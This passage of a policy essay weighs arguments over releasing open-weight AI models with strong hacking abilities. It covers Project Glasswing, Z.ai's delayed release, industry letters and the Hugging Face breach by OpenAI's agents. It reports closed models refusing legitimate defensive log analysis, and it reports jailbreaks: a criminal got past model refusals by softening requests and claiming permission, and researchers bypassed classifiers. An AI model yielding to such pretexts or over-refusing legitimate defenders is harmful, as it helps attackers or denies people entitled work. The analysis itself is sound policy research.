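Maintainers had fixed about 6% of the reported flaws by May, 9% by September and 4% by November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) emphasizes that only 217 of all 37,966 findings had been fixed, less than 0.6%. But Anthropic had reported only 13% of its findings, and maintainers can't fix flaws they don't know about. By 8 October, its staff had manually reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) quotes the company as saying it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

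The count of fixes is probably too low. Maintainers sometimes patch a flaw without announcing it, and Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, notes that Anthropic did not update the ledger from 22 May until about the start of September. Slow record-keeping may explain some of the apparent standstill since then, with only 15 new fixes in two months, but it can't explain all of it, because Anthropic wrote in May that several maintainers were badly overstretched and that some had asked it to report flaws more slowly.

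Anthropic also reported that serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average. That average can include only bugs that had already been patched, so it leaves out the slow cases. In May, 75 of the 530 serious bugs Anthropic had reported had been patched.

The share of findings that are real depends on who has checked them first. Six outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic, examined 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real vulnerabilities and 62.4% as serious ones. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had worked through by November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. VulnCheck links those reports to a new Anthropic scanner that leaves the checking to maintainers. Curl is only one project, and security researchers had examined it closely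 for years, so a model may well find more in other software. Still, reading false reports leaves maintainers less time for real ones.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier, one of the best-known writers on computer security, responded to the May update by calling the project "a fantastic PR move". He found it strange that almost nothing had been patched and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic withheld details because publishing them before users have updated would help attackers, which is the industry's usual reason. More became public later, and by 9 November VulnCheck had counted 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Attackers had exploited two of them. Defenders may have fixed the others in time, or attackers may never have needed them, but the count isn't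 enough to tell which.

A head start evidently helped companies that repair their own code with paid staff, but it has so far produced a long queue for software that depends on volunteers. Another result from Anthropic suggests that staff mattered more than exclusive access. In three weeks, its business customers patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale.

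The head start was also shorter than Anthropic had planned for. In June it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. On 29 September, less than four months later, Fasano and colleagues wrote that such models "have now arrived". They were referring to only one company's model, but anyone could download it.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai had itself delayed that release to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. In the model card, *GLM-5.3*, the company wrote that the model's cyber abilities "developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up the last stage of training. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters on 14 August that Z.ai had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Selected partners would get access first, and only verified users would get the most sensitive functions.

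Refusal training is the only one of these protections that comes with a downloaded model, and users can remove it. A company can limit a function to verified users of its own service, but anyone who downloads the weights gets everything the model can do.

The delay could also have given defenders time, much like a very short Glasswing. Axios reported that Z.ai offered to scan open-source projects for flaws and claimed its models had already found more than 2,400, over 1,000 of them serious. But Anthropic said a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, as long as the delay itself. Even a flaw that a partner found and reported on the first day might have been fixed only as the weights came out, before most users had installed the patch.

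There is little evidence that the delay made the released model hard to misuse. Fasano and colleagues bypassed its safeguards with simple techniques, and Kumari reports that several developers published altered versions within days of the launch. The model card later showed about 410,000 downloads in a month, which probably include many repeat and automated ones. The two-week delay may have made the model somewhat safer than it was on 14 August, but the card contains no safety assessment results that would allow a comparison.

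The delay may matter more as a precedent. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Reuters that as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had previously given safety as its public reason for delaying open weights. He took it as a sign that Chinese developers were managing these risks with more sophistication. Z.ai still argued for openness but accepted that a model's hacking ability can be a reason to wait.

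### The main objections

No American rule could have made Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, wait longer. Limits on American models may also push users towards Chinese ones. In June, Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 worldwide after the US government blocked foreign access to it. South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026) described the opportunity this gave Z.ai.

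Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might agree because it too would want to prevent biological weapons made with AI. That reasoning is weaker for hacking, since governments do a lot of it themselves and may not want to give up the tools. The limits on chip sales that Amodei favors don't need China's consent, and he argues that without American chips China can't build more powerful models than the US. But Chinese developers could still stay close behind. Amodei says distillation can bring them within a few months of the American lead, and CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind. A rule that bound only American developers would therefore have done little in 2026, when the open models causing most concern were Chinese.

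Criminals use closed models too, but supporters of limits can reply that the provider is at least able to stop them. Anthropic, for example, banned people who had used Claude in ways that could help develop biological weapons. This argument holds only if the provider notices the misuse, and it doesn't apply to the break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI was running the agents itself and had no customer to ban.

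Saxe, however, argues that if closed models are so well monitored, it makes no sense to keep the best ones from defenders, even though some attackers will get access too. He is objecting to limits on access to closed services, so a person could agree with him and still think that developers should not publish the weights of the strongest models.

Critics also argue that restrictions would favour the companies proposing them. In Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Amodei rejected the accusation that Anthropic was protecting its closed-model business. Fortune (2026) reported that three weeks later he complained of a false choice between those who think regulation hands control to a few companies and those who want to distribute AI widely, including through open models. His refusal to back a ban counts in his favour, because a ban would have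 removed cheap competitors from Anthropic's largest market. But chip controls and action against distillation would slow the same competitors, and a large company can pay for mandatory tests more easily than a small one. This commercial interest is a good reason to rely on outside evidence, such as CAISI's or SaferAI's, when judging the danger.

Z.ai made a related argument when it launched GLM-5.3, saying that small security teams and open-source developers should not have to depend on a few closed-model providers for advanced defensive tools. Anthropic's own numbers partly support this. In June it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. With the expansion it announced that day, Glasswing would reach about 200 organisations.

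## The view that the threat is serious but cannot be contained

Some people who expect AI to make cyberattacks much worse don't think holding back particular models will prevent this. They expect a comparable model to arrive soon from somewhere else, so they want governments and companies to patch faster and make networks harder to break into. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues made a general version of this argument before the releases of 2026. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argued that controlling which AI systems people build, and how those systems spread, becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. It proposed "societal adaptation", meaning steps that reduce the harm from a capability that has already spread, as a complement to controls.

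### What the Five Eyes agencies asked for

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, published a joint call to action. They expected the most advanced AI models to exceed industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence (Five Eyes agencies, 2026). "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote, without giving a number of months or naming a model. They also said AI was already making it easier for malicious people to get started and shortening the time between a vulnerability's discovery and its exploitation.

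The agencies addressed boards and executives, and asked them to take five practical steps:

- Cut unnecessary access and outside connections, and isolate systems that don't need to be exposed.
- Install security updates faster, especially on systems with long update cycles.
- Deal with old systems that no longer receive support.
- Limit who can reach critical systems, and require strong authentication.
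- Rehearse the response to a break-in, on the assumption that one will happen.

They also urged organisations to use AI to find their own vulnerabilities and spot unusual behaviour on their networks. They acknowledged that none of the five steps was new. Taking all of them would also make a company safer from hackers who don't use AI, so the advice is useful even if the forecast is wrong.

The agencies didn't mention open-weight models or say whether anyone should limit access to powerful ones. This is weak evidence of what they think, because a message to company boards about their own networks was unlikely to cover how AI developers release models. One of the five governments was also still trying to contain the technology. According to Aspen Digital, the Aspen Institute's technology policy programme, the export restrictions that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 also covered its Mythos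 5 model. The restrictions began ten days before the call to action and ended on 30 June.

### Uren's argument that the Mythos debate was moot

The idea that the agencies no longer believed anyone could keep AI's offensive abilities away from attackers comes from *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026). Tom Uren, who writes the security policy newsletter *Seriously Risky Business* and was formerly an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, agreed with them.

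Uren's evidence on open models was an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, which Moonshot released in late January 2026. On structured security tasks, the evaluators found it competitive with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, closed models released one to two months earlier. They found it weaker than those models at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Uren thought open models were speeding up the work of people who already knew what they were doing, but he didn't claim that an attacker could just tell one to run a whole campaign.

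Uren also described a hacker who had used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The security group OALABS Research obtained a copy of the hacker's working files, which showed that he had edited his CV on the hijacked server he was attacking from. He gave the models vague instructions, and they looked for exposed services, wrote exploit code and collected the data. Uren thought the hacker could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model small enough to run locally.

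That last step is Uren's judgement, since the hacker used only closed models. The case itself shows that the safeguards on those models failed. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time the hacker got his answer by softening the request and insisting that he had permission. Uren concluded that nobody can separate legitimate security work from crime without knowing the user's intent. The case also weakens the claim that a provider's logs deter attackers, although this hacker kept his CV on a hijacked server and may not be representative of more careful criminals.

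Uren wanted governments to prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model as strong as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. He argued that they should put less effort into mandatory safeguards and export bans and more into securing public and private systems, because keeping dangerous models from bad actors was "an unwinnable battle". His evidence in June did not fully support this conclusion. If open models were good enough for routine hacking but worse at finding new flaws, it could still be worth limiting a closed model that was unusually good at finding them. GLM-5.3, which Anthropic's staff considered comparable to Mythos Preview, later strengthened his case.

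### Saxe's emergency

Saxe, whose worry was that GLM-5.2 let attackers work without a provider's logs, was more specific about what they would do with it. He thinks most cybercrime isn't held up by any single task, so an AI agent that helps a little with many tasks could change it a great deal. Saxe expected several kinds of attack:

- A criminal could supervise a team of AI agents as they break into networks, spread through them and hold on to their access, checking on them only now and then.
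- Agents could write malware, the software for controlling infected machines, and small programs made for a single operation.
- Groups could find zero-days in private and build reliable exploits for them.
- Models could run long scams in convincing everyday language, winning a victim's trust before taking their money, with little human supervision.

He also predicted that criminals would sell access to open models as a service, as they already sell malware and stolen passwords.

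Saxe wanted policy to focus on getting AI to defenders quickly, both to companies' security teams and to the firms that build their products. He accepted that some attackers would gain access to closed models too. In a later interview with the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, he said the US government should have allowed Mythos and GPT-5.6 to be released sooner. Defenders had been fixing tens of thousands of vulnerabilities, while attackers relied mostly on deceiving people and exploiting known bugs.

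Saxe started the team at Meta that tested models' hacking abilities, so he knows the subject well, but he has since co-founded a security company and would benefit if defenders bought more AI. If attackers rarely need zero-days, as his evidence suggests, GLM-5.2's ability to find them adds less to the threat than it seems to, and the emergency must come mainly from agents that carry out the rest of the break-in.

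He was less certain in the interview than in June, when he had called the automation of attacks inevitable and likely within the year. He suggested that policymakers plan for three roughly equally likely outcomes: no change, a gradual worsening, or attackers with large numbers of AI agents. He saw no reason why a ransomware gang in Belarus would adopt AI faster than the consulting firm Deloitte. He was also looking for someone to run an organisation that would track how attackers use AI, because no government body was doing so.

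Part of the June forecast has come true. The Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026) describes an FBI alert of 13 November about ARTEX, a free tool that uses a language model to automate several stages of an attack. Attackers had used it against organisations in sectors including finance, government and healthcare, and in some cases went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. This is close to the supervised agents Saxe described. But ARTEX needs a language model to run, and the alert can't show that the attacks depended on open weights unless investigators establish which models the attackers used.

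### OpenAI's letter on collective defence

On 27 August OpenAI published an open letter warning of a "limited window to strengthen cyber defenses". Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported more than 100 signatories, and TechInformed later counted more than 150 besides OpenAI. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and major banks. Hugging Face also signed, about six weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems.

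The signatories of OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* expected AI-enabled attacks to become far more widespread and sophisticated "in the coming months". They divided the work among four groups:

| Group | What the signatories ask of it |
|---|---|
| Every organisation | Treat defence as an urgent priority, fix the worst weaknesses and check the fixes; use cheaper models for broad scanning and the best ones for the hardest problems |
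| Security and technology companies | Test defences continuously against the strongest AI; help operators of critical infrastructure install tools; share intelligence about threats |
| Governments | Pay for defence where essential services lack staff or money; speed up programmes that give vetted defenders access to strong models; impose costs on attackers |
| Leading AI companies | Provide model access, funding, training and practical help; make the actions of AI agents traceable |

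The letter sets no deadlines and, according to The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* (2026), contains no specific sums or financial commitments. Many signatories also sell the tools they want other organisations to adopt.

Like the Five Eyes agencies, the signatories didn't mention open weights. They wrote that the worldwide spread of cyber capabilities "can be a net positive" because no single company should control the future. But they also wanted more "trusted access" programmes, in which an AI company checks who people are before letting them use its strongest cyber tools. Such a programme makes sense only if the company keeps those tools from everybody else, at least for a while. The letter therefore supports a surge in defence but not Uren's view that withholding is futile.

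### What a delay of some months is worth

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, starts from much the same premise as Uren but still sees value in delaying attackers, even if they will eventually get the capability anyway. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she explains that the cost of reproducing a given AI capability falls quickly once somebody has achieved it. A government trying to block a particular capability, such as helping a novice hack the power grid, would therefore have to watch more people every year. She compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

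Toner therefore rejects permanent controls. She favours modest efforts to lengthen the "adaptation buffer", her term for the time before a capability becomes widely available. These include maintaining the existing pattern in which leading models stay private and open equivalents follow months or years later. Better forecasting also lengthens the buffer, because defenders can start preparing earlier. Toner, who says she isn't a security expert, suggests preparing the operators of critical infrastructure, building the newest models' abilities into widely used security products, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack.

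A more detailed plan comes from two researchers who have worked on AI and security at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, compare restricted access to a Covid lockdown, which buys time but cures nothing. China kept the virus out for two years, they argue, but had weaker vaccines and left many vulnerable elderly people unvaccinated, and a wave of deaths followed when it reopened. They put the lag of open-weight models at about eight months and want defenders to do three jobs in that time:

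- **Choosing whom to help first.** They would start with energy, water, transport and communications, and with software and security products on which many sectors depend.
- **Turning models into usable tools.** A water utility can't do much with bare access to a model. National laboratories could provide simulated control systems on which developers and operators test defensive tools without risking the real ones.
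- **Getting the tools installed.** Governments could pay for engineers to work inside hospitals, utilities and ports that can't afford to hire them.

Ee and Kraprayoon accept that restricting access delays useful products, makes developers' claims hard to check and divides organisations into those with access and those without. They also say that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a concrete plan for turning access into protection at the organisations that need it most.

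The software industry's timetable for disclosing vulnerabilities gives a rough idea of how much defenders can fix during a delay. Anthropic describes the convention as publishing a vulnerability 90 days after its discovery or, if a patch comes sooner, about 45 days after the patch. A slow but acceptable repair could therefore take about 135 days, including time for users to update. The release of GLM-5.3's weights was planned for about 143 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview. A flaw that defenders found in the first week could have gone through the whole process in that time, but one found in May would have needed a faster patch.

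Installing patches may be harder than writing them. Aspen Digital reports that organisations took a median of 43 days, up from 32, to fully resolve vulnerabilities that the US government lists as known to have been exploited. On average, attackers exploited a vulnerability less than a day after it became public. Aspen Digital wants the government to supply AI tools together with people who can check the results, since models alone would give overstretched teams more unverified findings than they could handle.

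Some of the most useful defensive work needs no advanced AI. According to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, 88% of incidents at large UK organisations began with a flaw in a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account or a weakness in a remote service. Stronger logins help against phishing and account misuse, and taking unnecessary services offline helps against the other two. Morgan Adamski of the consulting firm PwC told Axios that many mid-sized companies lack the resources to keep up, so extra months to prepare may do little for them unless they also get money or staff.

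There is some evidence that the lag still slowed attackers in October. A researcher with access to GPT-5.6 Sol had found serious flaws in PHP, which the maintainers had patched. For *php2shell*, a tester at the security company Hacktron gave several models a working exploit and asked them to adapt it to a copy of a real website. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six. The open model GLM-5.3 had not broken into the remote site after more than 20 hours, and two other open models failed at the first step. This was one task, set by a company that works on AI hacking, but it suggests that criminals limited to open models had a harder time while website owners were updating.

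Withholding a model's weights also does almost nothing for defenders if a rival is about to release equally capable ones. But if no comparable open model exists, releasing the weights ends the time all defenders have to prepare before the capability is openly available. The argument that others will soon match a release is therefore a much weaker excuse for the leading open-weight developer than for those that follow.

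## The view that defenders need open models

Some security experts and many technology companies argue that open-weight models give security teams better access than closed ones to AI that will do defensive work, so restricting open models would hurt defenders more than attackers. They say criminals would ignore a ban, keep the copies they had already downloaded or get around the safeguards on closed models, while hospitals and software companies that obeyed the law would lose a tool.

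### What closed models don't provide

Defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook who now works at the AI security start-up Corridor, argued in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, that a model can't write secure code if it can't find the flaws in its own work. Defenders also use proofs of concept, short pieces of code that show that a vulnerability is real. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports his view that they can give attackers a blueprint, but also help security teams understand what they have to protect.

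Developers of closed models block some of this work. Stamos said Anthropic trained Fable 5 to refuse offensive tasks and put a classifier in front of it, a simpler program that reads each request and cuts the connection if the request looks malicious. A classifier has the text of a request but not the sender's job, so it can mistake someone investigating an attack for the attacker. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told SecureWorld that he still uses Claude Opus 4.6 for security work because newer models increasingly refuse to process material from real attacks.

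Opus 4.6 is also a closed model, and developers choose how much their closed models refuse. Stamos said GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 would readily do what Fable was supposed to refuse. He was talking about finding and demonstrating flaws, while Krell meant material from real attacks, so both may be right. Developers could also relax their filters for customers they have checked. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic already make organisations register before using their models with the strongest hacking skills. But a company that has not registered may not have time to do so during an attack.

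Some data can't go to an outside company. Attack logs may contain working passwords, and many firms guard their source code closely, which eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* mentions as a reason for running GLM-5.2 in-house. Very large customers can sometimes get a closed model inside a protected system, but a small company is unlikely to. Stamos believes US government agencies use Anthropic's models on Amazon hardware, possibly including a cloud for top-secret work.

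Access to a closed model can also end without warning. In June 2026 a government order cut off customers' access to Fable 5 for more than two weeks, and SecureWorld points out that this caused an unplanned outage for anyone who had built the model into their work. UK AISI counts it as a benefit of open weights that no provider can change or withdraw a model once people depend on it. However, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) described reports that China was considering export controls on its open-weight models. Under such controls, an organisation relying on Z.ai's models would keep the copy it had but might not get the next one.

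### The June letter from security leaders

On 12 June Anthropic announced that the US Commerce Department had ordered it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for every customer. Two days later Stamos and other security leaders wrote an open letter asking Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to lift the order. More than 40 people had signed by that evening, and SC Media later counted more than 100. The signatories included Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security; Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode; and the computer scientist Paul Vixie.

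The government acted after Amazon, which runs Anthropic's models on its cloud, found ways past Fable's classifier. According to Stamos, Amazon's researchers got the model to find individual vulnerabilities and write proofs of concept. They did not claim that Fable could, like Mythos, search something as large as the Linux kernel for hours and then write working exploits. The signatories argued that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own Opus and Sonnet models and Chinese models such as Kimi 2.7 could all do what had alarmed the White House. In their view, the directive had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it.

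The signatories wanted two closed models back, and cited Chinese models as evidence that the ability was already available elsewhere. Someone could sign for that reason and still want Anthropic to keep the weights of Mythos 5 private. Stamos's defence of Fable relied partly on what Anthropic's safeguards had stopped it from doing, and those safeguards would not survive publication of the weights. The letter is therefore good evidence that many senior security people think cutting off a strong model harms defenders, but poor evidence of their views on open release.

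The signatories' argument is also weaker for Mythos 5 than for Fable 5. Stamos told Axios that only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could turn proofs of concept into fully autonomous attacks. If he is right, the fact that Kimi 2.7 could match Fable's disputed ability doesn't show that wider access to Mythos would add little risk.

Stamos told Axios that Chinese open-source models weren't far behind Fable in analysing security flaws, and called it "absolutely foolish" for the United States to shut down its best capabilities while China was collecting vulnerabilities. His employer, Corridor, later signed the industry letter on open weights.

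### Hugging Face's investigation

The most concrete example of defenders needing an open model comes from Hugging Face, which had to work out what had happened after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort important alerts from routine ones, flagged the intrusion. The security team then wanted AI agents to go through the full log of more than 17,000 recorded events.

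The team first sent the material to closed models through their developers' commercial services. The newsletter article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the channels the attacker used to control compromised machines.

Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The agents reconstructed the order of events, listed the login details the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoys. They also extracted technical traces that can help a security team recognise an intrusion. The company estimated that this took hours instead of days. The attacker's data, including the login details in it, stayed on Hugging Face's systems.

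Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that a company under attack can't have its tools refusing to examine malicious code or flagging its account. "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," he said. The company's written account was more restrained. It advised defenders to choose and check a capable model in advance, one they can run themselves, and added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so this qualification makes its account more believable.

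David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, drew a broader conclusion from the case, writing that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. That is an argument for closed models to refuse less, which would not require anyone to publish weights. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* credited GLM-5.2 with helping to "contain the intrusion". Hugging Face credited the model only with the analysis, though this may well have guided the steps it lists for ending the attack, which were closing the flaws, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing the stolen login details.

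The case supports the arguments about refusals and confidential data, but it involved one company and one task. Reading logs takes less offensive skill than writing exploits, so a rule that held back only the models most capable at hacking might have left GLM-5.2 available. Hugging Face also had unusually good equipment and staff. An organisation without enough hardware could avoid the refusals by renting the model from a hosting company, but it would then have to send its logs to that company.

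Hugging Face might also have avoided the refusals by arranging for a closed provider to recognise its security team, and it said it was sharing its experience with the providers. But the logs would still have gone to an outside company.

GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face partly because it rarely refuses requests. When CAISI tested the model, its safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits, and a criminal who downloads it gets the same help.

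### The July letter on open weights

Eight days after Hugging Face's disclosure, on 24 July, a group of companies and organisations published a letter called *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Press reports give different numbers of signatories mainly because the list kept growing:

| Date (2026) | Signatories | Notable names |
|---|---|---|
| 24 July | 25 | Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mozilla, CrowdStrike, the Linux Foundation |
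| About 27 July | 76, according to Cybersecurity Dive | Google, OpenAI, Cisco, Palo Alto Networks |
| 3 August | More than 270, according to Microsoft | Amazon, Cloudflare, SpaceX, Zscaler |

The names in each row are examples of companies on the list by that date. Some in the last row joined earlier. Anthropic was not on the list.

The letter reproduced in full in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is mostly about economics. Its signatories say that open weights let smaller organisations use advanced AI cheaply, keep the market competitive and give customers control of their data. Two of its ten paragraphs deal with security. The signatories argue that attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need models "with comparable capabilities" to detect attacks, simulate them and respond. They add that closed models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders can't see, and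 that relying on a few providers creates single points of failure.

The signatories also concede that a developer loses control of a model's weights after releasing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They conclude that governments should avoid prohibition and "premature restrictions" and tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms".

That conclusion fits badly with the concession, because proof of harm may come too late if nobody can reverse a release. The signatories could answer that restrictions also do harm by taking tools from defenders, and that nobody should accept this to prevent a harm that may never appear. But the letter contains no estimate of either harm, and it doesn't mention the Hugging Face incident or any other.

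Defenders' need for comparable models is a reason to give them access, which does not always require publishing weights. Mozilla, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, which all signed, had already used a closed model, Mythos Preview, through Project Glasswing. The argument for open models is stronger for the great majority of organisations, which are outside such programmes.

The letter also leaves out the other side's actual proposals, such as delaying release by a few months or testing models first, so companies with quite different views could sign it. OpenAI signed it a few weeks before Brockman's warning about open-weight models. Even Amodei, who disputes that broad access favours defenders, agrees that a ban would be wrong.

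Nvidia and 36 other companies made a more detailed version of the security case on 27 July, when they launched the Open Secure AI Alliance. Nvidia's list of partners has since passed 100, including security companies such as CrowdStrike, Fortinet and SentinelOne. The members want "both closed and open models", so that defenders can choose the right one for each job. They accept that people can use open models for attacks and strip out the safeguards, but argue that determined attackers will find powerful AI anyway. They recommend combining openness with strong safeguards, rules against malicious use, thorough testing and fast repairs.

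Of these, strong safeguards are the hardest to combine with openness, since anyone who downloads a model can remove them. Rules against malicious use still allow criminals to be punished if the police catch them. The members oppose only "blanket restrictions", so they could consistently accept a narrow rule for the few most dangerous models.

CrowdStrike (2026) also said it joined because the security community needs to understand how adversaries may use AI models. Defenders can learn more about an open model that criminals use if they can examine it directly. This is a good reason to let defenders study models that are already public, but it doesn't justify publishing a stronger one.

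### Who gains from open models

Many signatories would make money from wider use of open weights. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Shepard (2026) noted in Fortune that wider adoption would increase those sales. Hugging Face hosts open models, and cloud companies rent out machines to run them. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) found that a company's source of income helped predict its position. Cheap open models could also push down the prices Anthropic and OpenAI can charge.

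OpenAI and Google are partial exceptions because they signed the letter even though they mostly sell closed models. But the letter committed them to nothing, so they gave up little by signing. John Strand, the owner of Black Hills Information Security, told SecureWorld that many of the new AI security initiatives were attempts to set industry standards before governments could legislate. The commercial interests don't make the arguments wrong, but they are a reason to give the number of companies that agree less weight than cases such as Hugging Face's, where outsiders can at least examine what a company says it did.

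### The comparison with open-source software

The July signatories wrote that open-source software had shown that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity", and suggested that the same could be true of AI. *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026), from the Linux Foundation, also draws on the history of open-source software, which now runs much of the internet. The foundation supports many open-source projects.

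Anyone can read the code of open-source software, find the faulty lines and propose a correction. Others can check the correction, and everyone who installs the update is protected. An open model's weights are also visible, but they are numbers, and nobody can identify which ones make the model willing to write ransomware. Without the training data and code, which are usually private, outsiders often can't tell which part of the training caused a problem.

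| | Open-source program | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can see | Code that people can read line by line | Billions of numbers, usually without the training data |
| How they find a fault | Read the code or test the program | Test the model or study its inner workings |
| How they repair it | Correct the faulty lines | Train the model further or put a filter around it |
| Who benefits from the repair | Everyone who installs the update | Everyone who switches to the repaired version or uses the filter |

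Outsiders with access to weights can still test a model as often as they like without its developer's permission, and UK AISI uses such access for some of its safety research. Outsiders can also build protections around a model. In July the French company Mistral released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that screens text and images according to rules written in plain language, The Next Web reported. A bank could put it in front of the model its customers use.

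Software updates work because the people who need them usually want them, so whether the comparison works depends on whom the fault harms. If attackers can hijack a company's AI agent by hiding instructions in a document it reads, the company will want a repair and install it, much as it would a software update. But if the fault is that the model helps people break into networks, the users who matter most are criminals, who have no reason to install a repaired version. They will keep the old weights or remove the correction.

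The signatories also use "vulnerabilities" in two senses. They say researchers can find weaknesses in open models, which depends on access to the weights. They also say defenders can use open models to find flaws in ordinary software. Finding software flaws depends on the model's skill and on who can use it, and Mythos Preview has found thousands without anyone outside Anthropic seeing its weights.

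Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that Mazin Gilbert, who runs the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, accepted that everyone, including attackers, can see the vulnerabilities in an open model, but said that this also makes it possible to fix them. He added that companies must invest in the maintainers who do the repairs. Open-source software shows why this investment matters. The OpenBSD and FFmpeg flaws sat in public code for many years, and maintainers have been slow to fix the flaws that Anthropic reports to them. But Anthropic could scan those projects without asking for permission because their code was public.

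The comparison is much closer for the software around a model. An AI agent needs a harness, the program that gives the model tools and carries out its instructions. People can read and correct a harness like any other code, and several members of the Open Secure AI Alliance have published theirs. Hugging Face has contributed Safetensors, a file format for weights that prevents downloaded files from running hidden code when opened. Defenders benefit from these tools whether the model is open or closed, and none of the main proposals for limiting open release would restrict them.

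### SaferAI's reply

Delangue has also argued that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, the non-profit that tested GLM-5.2, calls this overstated. He told TechCrunch, as summarised by The Next Web, that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. He concluded that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

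Papadatos offered an example, not measurements, but organisations are slow to patch even flaws already under attack, which supports his view. So do the IST respondents who expected AI to favour attackers in the near term. Saxe's comparison of a ransomware gang with Deloitte points the other way, but Papadatos was thinking of a hospital, and both could be right about their own examples.

Few hospitals will run a model like GLM-5.2 themselves, but they can benefit if the companies that protect them use one. The largest of those companies, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, already have early access to the best closed models, so open weights matter more to small security firms, volunteer maintainers and organisations outside the United States, which the June directive was meant to cut off. If Chinese developers all delayed their strongest models by a few months, these defenders would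 still have the previous open ones. Those may be good enough for reading attack logs, as Hugging Face did, but less useful for finding new flaws before a well-equipped attacker does.

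## The view that the danger is overstated

Some security specialists think much of this dispute rests on an exaggerated threat. They accept that the newest models find real flaws, often faster than people do. But they doubt this will let criminals do much they couldn't already do, and they distrust the companies that warn about it. If these specialists are right, publishing a strong model's weights matters less than either opponents or supporters of release believe.

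### An exploit is only one step

Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI cybersecurity official, told Reuters in May 2026 that "our adversaries have gotten really good without AI." She added, in Vicens's *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated*, that ransomware attacks were already happening in under an hour and that most threats still didn't rely on AI. A gang that gets into a company with a stolen password and locks its files within an hour gains little from a zero-day vulnerability.

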